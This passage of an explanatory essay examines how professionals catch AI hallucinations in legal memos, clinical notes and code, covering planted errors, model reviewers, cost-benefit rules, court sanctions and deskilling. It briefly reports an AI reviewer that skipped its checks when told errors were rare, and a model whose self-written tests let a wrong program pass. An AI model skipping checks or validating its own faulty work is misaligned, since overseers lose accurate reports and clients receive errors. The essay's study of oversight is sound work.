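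Some fake items are easier to find because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 images from an airport's system and considered about a third of such images unrealistic. Some bombs seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would not hide one. Such flaws seem to have only a small effect on detection. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a later experiment with 83 officers, found that items were easier to spot when they lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag. According to the paper's calculations, officers at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the fake items without this giveaway, instead of 11.7%.

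Planted items may help people find real ones, as well as measure their performance. This is harder to establish at an airport, so the best evidence comes from a laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no more false alarms. In a later experiment, the extra displays helped even when nobody told the students whether they had found the Ts in them, so the main reason seems to be that targets no longer felt rare. Becker and colleagues also cite field research in which airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that hadn't, but the size of the benefit is hard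 to judge because performance data from the system are secret in the United States.

In another of their experiments, students searched for either a T or an O, and in one version every planted target was the same letter. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking gave no sign that planting made students inspect more of the display. Instead, planting drew their eyes towards shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often. A firm that planted only invented cases might therefore make its lawyers better at spotting invented cases, while they went on missing exceptions to deadlines. The researchers deliberately chose letters with little in common, though, and real errors may be more alike.

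### Paying reviewers to find planted errors

Paying reviewers for accurate work gets more expensive as a system improves, so Yin and colleagues propose paying them for planted errors instead. The firm puts a known error into a share ρ of the tasks and pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. Suppose, as before, that a reviewer who makes an effort e catches that share of the errors, at a cost of e²/2. If the reviewer can't tell which tasks contain a planted error and is indifferent to risk, the expected gain per task is

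ρbe − e²/2

A little more effort raises the expected bonus at the rate ρb and the cost at the rate e, so the reviewer stops where

e = ρb

The system's own error rate, p, does not appear in this formula. If the firm plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10, the reviewer makes an effort of 0.5 and catches half of all errors, whether the system is wrong 10% of the time or 0.01%. The bonuses cost the firm 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task on average. In the earlier example, paying for accuracy cost almost 50 per task for the same effort when p was 1%. The firm also has to pay someone to make the planted errors, but that cost doesn't grow as p falls either.

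Reviewers' effort depends on how likely they think it is that a given task contains a planted error. If some planted errors look artificial, reviewers will suspect the ordinary-looking tasks less. If their suspicion of those tasks fell from 5% to 4%, their effort on them would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. If they could always recognise a planted error without checking, they would make no effort on the other tasks.

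Yin and colleagues therefore favor reusing real mistakes that the system made and someone corrected, since these would not look artificial. But a firm can reuse only the mistakes that somebody caught. Its stock would contain many invented cases and few of the omissions that nobody noticed, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would get better mainly at finding invented cases.

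The theory is about people paid to label data, and so far the evidence for it comes from simulations. When Yin and colleagues applied their full method to survey and protein data, it cut the cost of a given level of precision by about 70% to 80%. But the simulated labellers chose their effort by a formula, so the result shows that the statistics work if people behave as the theory predicts. A salaried lawyer with a reputation and a licence to protect may respond differently to a bonus for each error found. Some might work harder without any bonus because a colleague will know what they missed.

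### Planting errors in professional work

The first practical problem is removing the planted errors. Suppose 1% of a firm's memos contain a real error, the firm plants errors in 5% of its memos, and lawyers catch half of all errors. If nobody removes the planted errors that the lawyers miss, about 3% of the finished memos will contain an error, compared with 1% if the firm had planted no errors and reviewed nothing.

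Airport software removes the fake bomb from the image, and a company that buys data labels can discard the tasks it planted. A planted error in a legal memo is harder to contain because a lawyer may paste a paragraph into an email before approving the whole document. A firm could have its software lock each draft until the lawyer approves it, then reveal the error and restore the original text. A hospital could lock draft messages to patients in the same way. Planting a wrong dose would be reckless if a nurse might see the draft before the error is removed.

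Omissions are also hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues built test notes for their study of model reviewers, they tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Omissions may be easier to plant in a legal memo, since deleting one sentence about Rule 4(a)(1)(B) could be enough, but the person deleting it has to know that it matters.

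A firm would also need many planted errors before it could judge individual lawyers by the results. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake items per officer gave a score just reliable enough for a first indication, and that more than 200 were needed on average if the score had consequences for the officer. If a firm planted one error in 5% of its memos, a lawyer would have to review 2,000 memos to meet 100 of them. If it instead planted errors in 5% of the claims, a 30-claim memo would contain one or two, and 67 memos would be enough. Even with few planted errors per lawyer, the firm could pool the results to estimate how much its lawyers miss as a group, which almost no firm knows today.

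Finally, planted errors may damage trust in both the tool and the employer. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed people in German-speaking countries about ChatGPT. 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some apparently lost trust during the survey, after reading an example of a hallucination, which suggests a demonstration can unsettle people as much as an error in their own work. A lawyer who came to distrust an accurate tool might start overruling its right answers, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did with perfect advice. Revealing each planted error immediately would help, because the lawyer would learn that the tool hadn't made it.

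Trust in the employer may be the harder problem. Airport officers know that the system monitors them, and European rules require extra training for those who score too low. Lawyers and doctors are less used to such monitoring and might see it as a trap. None of these studies measured how much they would mind.

### Warnings and other cues

Putting a warning on the screen would be much easier, but the one ChatGPT displays didn't make medical students more cautious in a randomised trial described in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The 186 fourth-year students each diagnosed three written cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other of two possible diagnoses. Blanchard and colleagues report in their review that students who saw the warning prominently displayed followed the advice as much as those who didn't. The cases were deliberately ambiguous,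 so the trial can't show whether the students would have caught a clear error.

Another experiment in the review is harder to reconcile with the safety-net view, on which a visible hallucination helps by reminding experts that the system can be wrong. Measures that drew attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific falsehoods they read. If a general reminder doesn't help people resist a specific falsehood, a hallucination may not help much either, although an error in one's own work is surely more memorable than a line of small print.

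A stronger measure is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs on decisions about nutrition. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they liked the most protective designs least. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians committed first, yet some still switched from right answers to wrong ones.

Forcing people to slow down may achieve even less. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to help people find rare targets, including a compulsory delay before responding and live feedback on which parts of the display they had not yet viewed. For a legal memo, writing a full independent answer would take the 300 minutes that the tool was supposed to save. A lawyer could instead write down just the deadline before opening the draft, which would take only a few minutes and probably require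 reading the rule.

Software can also highlight the words in which a model has the lowest confidence. Blanchard and colleagues report that this highlighting has changed people's behaviour in experiments, but they think organisations are unlikely to offer it. They also describe a study in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how sure users were and how often the model was right.

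Suppose a tool highlights six of a memo's 30 claims, and those six include 80% of the errors. At five minutes per claim, checking only the highlighted ones takes half an hour instead of two and a half hours, but misses a fifth of the errors. Whether the time saved justifies this depends on how serious the missed errors are. Highlighting, like abstention, works only if the model is less confident where it is wrong. Highlighting also can't reveal the missing 60-day exception, because there are no words to highlight.

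### Why a source link can help or mislead

The evidence for source links is better, but it seems to conflict. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. Explanations, by contrast, can increase reliance on both wrong and right answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a link makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to check.

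However, links can also lead readers to trust an answer without checking it. Ryser and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant, and that their trust typically falls once they check. Following a link helps, but it isn't always enough. Chanda and colleagues' physicians read the cited passages and were still misled by ones that covered the right subject without settling the question.

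In the veterans' memo, how much a link to the source would help depends on the error. A link for *Dunmore* would lead nowhere, or to a different case, so one click would expose the fabrication. A link for Rule 4(a)(5) would lead to the real rule, and the lawyer would have to read it closely to see that the memo had misstated it. The link for the 30-day deadline would lead to a sentence that matches the memo. If it displayed only that sentence, the lawyer would be less likely to see the exception in the next paragraph than if they had opened the whole rule without a link.

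The most promising measure in the review is to tell people where a system tends to fail. In three kinds of task, Cabrera and others gave people short descriptions of an AI system's weak spots, and those people caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately. A law firm might warn its lawyers that the tool finds relevant cases well but often overlooks special rules for government agencies. Unlike a general warning, this tells the lawyers what to look up, and it could help them catch omissions. But somebody has to find the pattern first and then check that it still holds after each update. The evidence is also thin. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared error-prone content with safer content to see whether people check the risky parts more carefully.

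### Checks that don't depend on attention

Some checks work however tired or trusting the reviewer is, because a computer carries them out. Running a program exposes an invented function, but not a mistake that raises no error message. Tests can find some of those mistakes. For the program that sorts a firm's court deadlines, a test could supply 10 March and 2 March and require that 2 March come first. The version that sorts dates as text would fail. But somebody has to think of testing those dates. If the model writes both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misreading of the firm's request, and the wrong program will pass.

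Mathematicians can check far more. In a proof checker such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether each step follows logically. A step that relies on an invented theorem fails, and so does a proof that skips a case. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it the next month. But Douglas, Gross and others wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the earlier human work it rests on had not received proper credit.

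A proof checker can't detect a missing acknowledgement, because the acknowledgement doesn't affect the logic. It also can't verify that the formal theorem means what its author intended. The legal memo has the same problem. A program could confirm that 30 days after 2 March is 1 April, but the client would still have the wrong deadline because the memo uses the wrong rule.

Software can extract each legal citation and search for it in a database. This flags *Dunmore* in seconds, as long as the database is complete enough for a failed search to be good evidence that a case doesn't exist. A look-up doesn't check what the cases say, so it misses misstatements and omissions. Adding a language model that reads the cases helps with misstatements, though the system that Liu and colleagues tested still missed about one in six misrepresented cases. Someone who holds the safety-net view might worry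 that lawyers will become less careful once software has removed the obvious fabrications. If so, the firm could plant some misstatements to give the lawyers practice at catching errors the software misses.

### Asking a second model

A second language model can review almost any text, including notes and memos that can't be run as code, but it is weak at detecting omissions. In Fox and colleagues' August 2026 study, model reviewers did little better than chance at this, even when they could compare a clinical note with a complete version of it. The task is harder in a hospital, where the reviewer has only one version and must decide whether to raise an alarm.

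The table shows how four approaches did on single notes. The reviewers had the transcript of the consultation in every case.

| How the model reviewed the note | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score from 0 to 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| One prompt that lists the facts, then checks each | 36.9% | 6.2% |
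| Separate steps to list the facts and check each | 24.6% | 2.7% |

The first two approaches are nearly useless, because they flag complete notes almost as often as incomplete ones. Rewording the instructions mostly made the reviewers flag more texts without making them better at telling faulty texts from sound ones. On a separate set of 300 medical texts, in which physicians had marked added errors, also telling the reviewers to check for completeness raised the share of faulty texts flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it raised the share of sound texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" fails because it doesn't give a model anything specific to check. Their better methods first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note, so the model always has a particular fact to look for.

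Even the better methods miss most omissions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 notes leave out something important. The single prompt would flag about 37 of them, along with 56 complete notes, so only two in five of its alarms would be correct. The separate steps would flag about 25 incomplete notes and 24 complete ones, and each alarm would identify the missing fact, which makes it quicker to check. But in the researchers' tests, the separate steps cost about ten times as much per note. Neither method worked when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when an examination finding was left out of its own section but included in the summary.

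A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first, or accept its output with too little checking. Lijo's AI reviewer skipped its checks when he told it that the drafter rarely made errors, so a firm would benefit from planting errors for its AI reviewers too.

Listing facts is harder in law because no transcript contains everything a memo should cover. A firm would have to write its own list of questions, and a short list may not be enough. When Fox and colleagues had a model write a checklist of about 25 items for each consultation, the reviewer picked out the incomplete note from a pair only 65% of the time. For the veterans' memo, though, asking whether a federal agency was a party to the case would have been enough. A lawyer who thinks to ask that probably already knows about the 60 days, but once a firm has written the question, software can apply it to every memo about an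 appeal.

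## What each position implies for professional use

A firm has to decide who may use an AI tool, on which work, and how much of the output somebody must check. On the safety-net view, only experts should use it, because novices would miss too many errors. The firm would budget for a full review of every draft. It would also worry if nobody found a mistake for months, because it couldn't tell from its records whether the tool had improved or the reviewers had stopped looking.

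A firm that regards hallucination as a defect would do most of its work before buying a tool. It would set a maximum error rate for each task, prefer tools that abstain when they lack support for an answer, and ask vendors to prove that their products stay within the limit. Williams argues that this proof must be specific to the task, the version of the tool and the kind of document, because a result on clean text doesn't carry over to a 500-page scanned record. Legal aid organisations in New York are advised to track the share of drafts that reviewers accept on first review, but Williams warns that a high share may mean either that the tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient.

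Proving that a tool meets a strict limit takes a lot of work. For a limit of one false citation in 400, the statistical rule that Lijo uses requires checking about 1,200 citations without finding an error. At five minutes each, the checks take 100 hours, and the tool's next update could make the result worthless. A vendor's tests can serve all its customers, which is a good reason to demand the evidence from vendors.

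The two firms would still do many of the same things. Both would have a person compare every citation in a court filing with its source, and neither would rely on a model to confirm that its own quotations were accurate. Both also need to measure the error rate, p, and the detection rate, q. The first firm needs an estimate of p to tell whether its reviewers are catching fewer errors, and the second needs to know q to set a sensible limit.

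### Where the advice conflicts

The two positions conflict most clearly over novices. The safety-net view implies keeping the tool away from them, while the defect view implies that they would gain the most from a sufficiently accurate one. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Forbidding them to use chatbots would keep some invented cases out of court, but they would still lack adequate legal help.

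Restricting the tool to experts may not keep novices' errors out of a firm's work. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the leading English ruling on invented authorities, the High Court also dealt with a man's £89.4 million claim against a bank. The claimant had researched the law himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on the research in a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations put to the court in that claim, 18 were to cases that did not exist.

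High volumes cause a different conflict. Marks & Clerk point out that legal AI may process thousands of pages in the time a lawyer takes to read one, so a firm may be gaining speed by giving up the review that would make the tool safe. If a firm runs 10,000 short documents a month through a tool and each takes five minutes to review, it needs 833 hours of review, or more than five people working full-time. On the safety-net view, the firm should process fewer documents. On the defect view, it can leave most of them unread once the error rate is low enough and concentrate its reviewers on the riskiest output, as Marks & Clerk recommend. The second plan is more practical, but it works only if someone has measured the error rate.

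They also disagree about how much a more accurate model is worth. Suppose one model gets 3% of citations wrong and a more expensive one gets 1% wrong, and each false citation that reaches a court costs $10,000. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in both cases, the better model cuts the share of false citations they miss from 0.6% to 0.2%, which saves $40 per citation. Someone who holds the safety-net view would expect reviewers to check the better model's work less carefully. If they catch only 40% of its errors, 0.6% still get through, and the firm gains only some of its reviewers' time. A trial of both models with planted errors would show whether reviewers do catch a smaller share of the better model's errors.

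### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of a check

A firm can make many of these decisions without choosing a side. In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant Cook recommends weighing the harm an error would do against the effort of checking for one. Generating a picture is an ideal use of AI because mistakes rarely matter and a glance is enough to check it. The tasks to avoid are those where errors are serious and checking takes a lot of work, unless the firm can make the errors less harmful or the checking easier.

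This can be written as a rule. A check is worth doing when

p × d × L > c

where p is the error rate, d is the share of errors that the check corrects, L is the cost of an error that gets through (less the cost of fixing it), and c is the cost of the check. The table applies the rule to four tasks. The costs are invented, with a professional's time priced at $5 a minute. The last column is c divided by d × L, the error rate at which checking starts to pay.

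| Task | Cost of a check | Cost of an uncaught error | Share of errors caught | Check if the error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation in a court filing | $25 | $10,000 | 95% | 0.26% |
| Clinical note | $10 | $500 | 33% | 6% |
| Change to code that calculates court deadlines | $100 | $50,000 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Recommendation in a strategy memo | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | 50% | 4% |

GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its legal citations in Liu and colleagues' tests. That is about 25 times the threshold above which checking saves money, so a lawyer should look up every citation before filing. If a mistake in rough notes would waste only $200 of someone's time, the threshold rises to 13%, so a citation there can go unchecked until someone wants to rely on it.

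Finding a missing authority, such as the 60-day exception in the veterans' memo, means redoing the research. If this costs $1,500 per memo, finds 90% of crucial omissions and prevents a $50,000 loss each time it finds one, it pays when more than one memo in 30 has such an omission. But a lawyer who redoes the research has saved nothing by using the tool. One option Williams lists for such cases is to split the task and use the tool only for the parts the lawyer can verify. In the veterans' memo, the lawyer could work out the deadline and have the model draft the rest.

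**Clinical note.** The 33% is the physicians' detection rate in Biro's experiment. If anything like 31% of notes contain an error, reading them is clearly worthwhile, but reviewers would miss most of the errors. The hospital therefore also has to decide whether the reviewed notes are good enough to use at all. If reviewers fixed a third of the 31% of AI notes in which Palm and colleagues found hallucinations, about 21% of all the AI notes would still contain one, roughly the same as the 20% for notes that physicians wrote. On those figures, the tool saves time with little loss of accuracy. However, the estimate uses a detection rate from a different task and treats all errors as equally serious, when some, such as an unrecorded allergy, matter more than others.

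**Code change.** Automatic tests cost almost nothing, so the firm should always run them. The $100 in the table pays for an experienced programmer to look for silent mistakes. If 10% of changes contain one, this review is worth $2,500 for the deadline calculator but only $2.50 for a change to the colour of a button, where a mistake costs $50.

The rule can mislead in the case Cook warns about, where the user isn't a programmer. A person who can't read code will catch no errors, so d is zero and, under the rule, a check isn't worth doing, but that doesn't make the code safe. The firm can go ahead without a check if errors are rare or harmless. If the reviewer just couldn't find them, the firm needs a different reviewer or shouldn't use the output.

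**Strategy memo.** A consultant can check the memo's facts the same way as citations. The recommendation is much harder to check, because nobody can look up whether a company should enter a new market, and the client may never learn that the advice was bad. In the table, the firm pays for an independent second analysis. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the second analyst corrects half of them, the average benefit is $25,000, slightly more than the analysis costs. But second analysts also talk clients out of good plans. If that happens in just 1% of the cases where the memo was right, the average loss is $9,500, and the second analysis is no longer worth buying.

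Whether errors keep people alert doesn't change the rule, but it does change the numbers people put into it. A lawyer who has seen no false citations for a year may put p at zero and stop checking for them. Few organisations have good numbers. Williams cites a 2026 survey in which 83% of in-house legal leaders couldn't measure whether their spending on AI was working.

### What professional rules assume

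The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA, 2026), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its guidance *Effective supervision* on 12 June, after a Court of Appeal ruling on what unauthorised staff may do in litigation. Only two short paragraphs concern AI. In them, the SRA tells firms to subject AI-assisted output to appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement, and to make sure that an authorised person keeps ultimate responsibility. The guidance doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or how much of a draft firms should check.

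Its advice on supervising people is more detailed, and much of it resembles the cost rule. A supervisor should check more where a mistake could send a client to prison or get them deported, and more for a trainee than for someone with a long record of good work. For low-risk, standardised work, a small sample may be enough, provided it includes work that the supervisee didn't ask the supervisor to look at. Checking such work is also important with AI, since a model's most dangerous errors are in passages that it doesn't mark as doubtful. A track record is a weaker guide with AI, because a vendor can replace the model behind a tool overnight.

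The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, relies more directly on evidence about accuracy. According to Williams, it requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". This should appeal to someone who sees hallucination as a defect, because it allows lighter review of a better tool. Williams doubts that lawyers can apply this standard safely. In his example, a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents then has it draft arguments from a larger set of long ones. The lawyer may not notice that the earlier experience is weak evidence of how the tool will perform on the new task.

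The courts have been stricter. In *Ayinde*, the High Court held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them to advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it covers those who rely on a trainee's work. An earlier tribunal had suggested reducing the risk by telling the tool not to answer if it isn't sure, but the High Court didn't think this would materially help. That is a fair view of an instruction typed into a chatbot, but it shouldn't count against tools trained to abstain when unsure.

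The leading American ruling is the Fifth Circuit's *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). The court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to write most or all of a brief, had not verified it, and had then not been fully forthcoming about it. It listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court had earlier considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output, but decided that existing rules were enough. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* describes another 2026 appeal in which judges used an existing rule to punish two lawyers over more than 24 fake citations.

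The Fifth Circuit also wrote that the hallucination problem has "no end in sight". It cited OpenAI's explanation of why models hallucinate, although OpenAI's researchers reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. The ruling does not depend on whether the problem will end, because the lawyer would have had the same duty even if her tool had invented only one quotation a year.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, and remain aware of automation bias. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. It won't cover all professional work. A system that helps a judge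 research the law is high-risk, but one that helps a private lawyer draft a memo generally isn't.

These rules mostly assign responsibility and don't address the dispute about hallucination. None of them treats errors as useful. Like the safety-net view, though, they assume that a careful expert will catch the machine's errors, and the evidence from physicians suggests that this is optimistic. Williams thinks the New York authorities have made a similar mistake by prescribing training, checklists and review because they lack evidence about how often the tools fail. In one case he cites, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed hallucinations even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

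The New York courts' policy for their own judges and staff declares general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing because they may fabricate citations. This makes the defect view a rule, but the rule covers a whole class of tools and sets no error rate that a better tool could meet. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches, since Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and requires providers to state how accurate they are.

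### Blame without the power to check

One objection to rules that put responsibility on the reviewer is that reviewers often lack the means to do the job. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe people who risk becoming "liability sponges" or "moral crumple zones". A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that others caused, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the rest of the car.

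Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks on their own. They argue that people can intervene in time only if they know enough about what the agent can do, can see well enough what it is doing, and have real control over it, so a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. They agree with the safety-net view that people can grow complacent about very reliable agents, but they want builders to make the agents' work easier to inspect rather than make the agents worse. They also want employers to assign oversight only to people with the necessary time, training, authority and expertise.

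A lawyer reviewing a memo has an easier task than someone supervising an agent, because the memo doesn't change during the review. But the lawyer may have just as little time. *Ayinde* arose from a homelessness claim brought by Haringey Law Centre, a charity with few staff and a very large caseload. A pupil barrister, still in training, had written an argument for the claim that cited five non-existent cases. She denied using AI for her research. The charity had never checked barristers' citations. The High Court accepted that the charity was overstretched, but said this arguably made professional standards even more important, and referred its chief executive, a solicitor, to the SRA.

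The judges looked beyond the most junior person when assigning blame. They cleared the charity's paralegal completely, because she had passed every concern to her supervisor or the barrister and followed instructions. They also asked the barristers' regulator to examine whether the barrister's chambers had supervised her properly. They warned that in future cases they would ask whether managing partners and heads of chambers had taken practical steps to prevent such errors, because guidance alone had not been enough.

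This is the basis of the best reply to Passi and Singh, which is that liability gives firms a reason to pay for review. The chief executive has since told his colleagues to check every citation that a barrister gives them. The SRA's guidance includes a fictional example of how the process should work on a larger scale. One part-time lawyer at a claims firm supervises 12 paralegals, who send out letters that ignore what the firm already knows. After the regulator investigates, the firm hires three full-time lawyers and has supervisors check randomly chosen files every month, but it is still fined £30,000. *Misuse of AI* (2026), an SRA warning notice, adds that using AI doesn't "diminish or transfer" a solicitor's responsibilities and that supervisors may also be in breach if false citations reach a court. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between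 July 2025 and July 2026.

However, a fine changes behaviour only if it is large enough. Suppose checking the 20 citations in a brief costs $500. At GPT-5.1's error rate, an unchecked brief has a 74% chance of containing at least one false citation, and checking reduces this to about 6%. If the only penalty is a $2,500 fine, checking is worth the money as long as the lawyer expects the court to notice at least 29% of the briefs with false citations. If a better model gets only 0.5% of citations wrong, an unchecked brief has less than a 10% chance of containing a false one. The fine would then have to be more than $5,500 to justify checking, even if the court noticed every time. Most lawyers presumably fear the damage to their reputation more than the fine, but that fear also weakens as errors become rarer.

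De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) reach a similar result with an economic model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. In the model, a professional uses AI advice to decide whether to go ahead with something that might harm other people, such as building to a new design. The professional can pay to check the advice, and the developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but the professional can't see how much the developer has spent. If the professional is liable for the harm, they have the right incentive to check. Making the developer liable weakens that incentive but gives the developer a reason to improve the system.

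De Chiara and colleagues conclude that holding professionals liable is worthwhile only if it makes them check. Once the underlying technology is accurate enough for society to do without checks, the developer should be liable instead. Before that point, improving the technology can backfire because professionals stop making checks that are still needed, which is the safety-net argument. They also find that the system can end up less accurate when people get better at catching errors. Their model contains no data and assumes that professionals know how good the underlying technology is. But it shows a gap in the courts' approach, since fining a lawyer gives the developer little reason to improve the tool.

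### Who will check the work in ten years

All of these arrangements require people who can recognise an error, a skill usually learned by doing the work oneself. The SRA requires at least one supervisor of a firm's regulated work to have practised as a lawyer for three years. A lawyer who spent all three years tidying up AI-generated drafts could meet that requirement.

Experienced people can lose skills too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% after. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients examined without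 it may have differed between the two periods.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on learning in which 52 developers completed tasks with a software library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to catch a model's mistakes. The test came straight after a short exercise, so it can't show how developers would do after a year. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code, though they may have been keener to learn in the first place.

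AI scribes could have a similar effect on medical students. Students who write up a consultation themselves have to decide which of the patient's remarks matter. If they edit a scribe's note instead, those decisions are already made and they can't see what was left out, so editing would give them the least practice with omissions. But students who no longer have to type may listen better, and a teacher could ask them for the important findings before showing them the note.

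Juniors can learn from other people's drafts if they check them against the sources. Lande's model is cite-checking by law students, but those students also write their own papers, and an editor looks at what they missed. The barrister in *Ayinde* said that nobody had checked any of her written work in the second half of her training, though her chambers disputes that she lacked supervision. A firm that wants its juniors to become competent reviewers could have them research some memos from scratch and compare the results with the AI's version, although clients may not want to pay for the extra hours.

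Training is also the safety-net view's weakest point, because that view relies on experts more than the defect view does. If AI drafts leave the next generation of experts less able to spot errors, a tool with today's error rate will do more harm in ten years than it does now.
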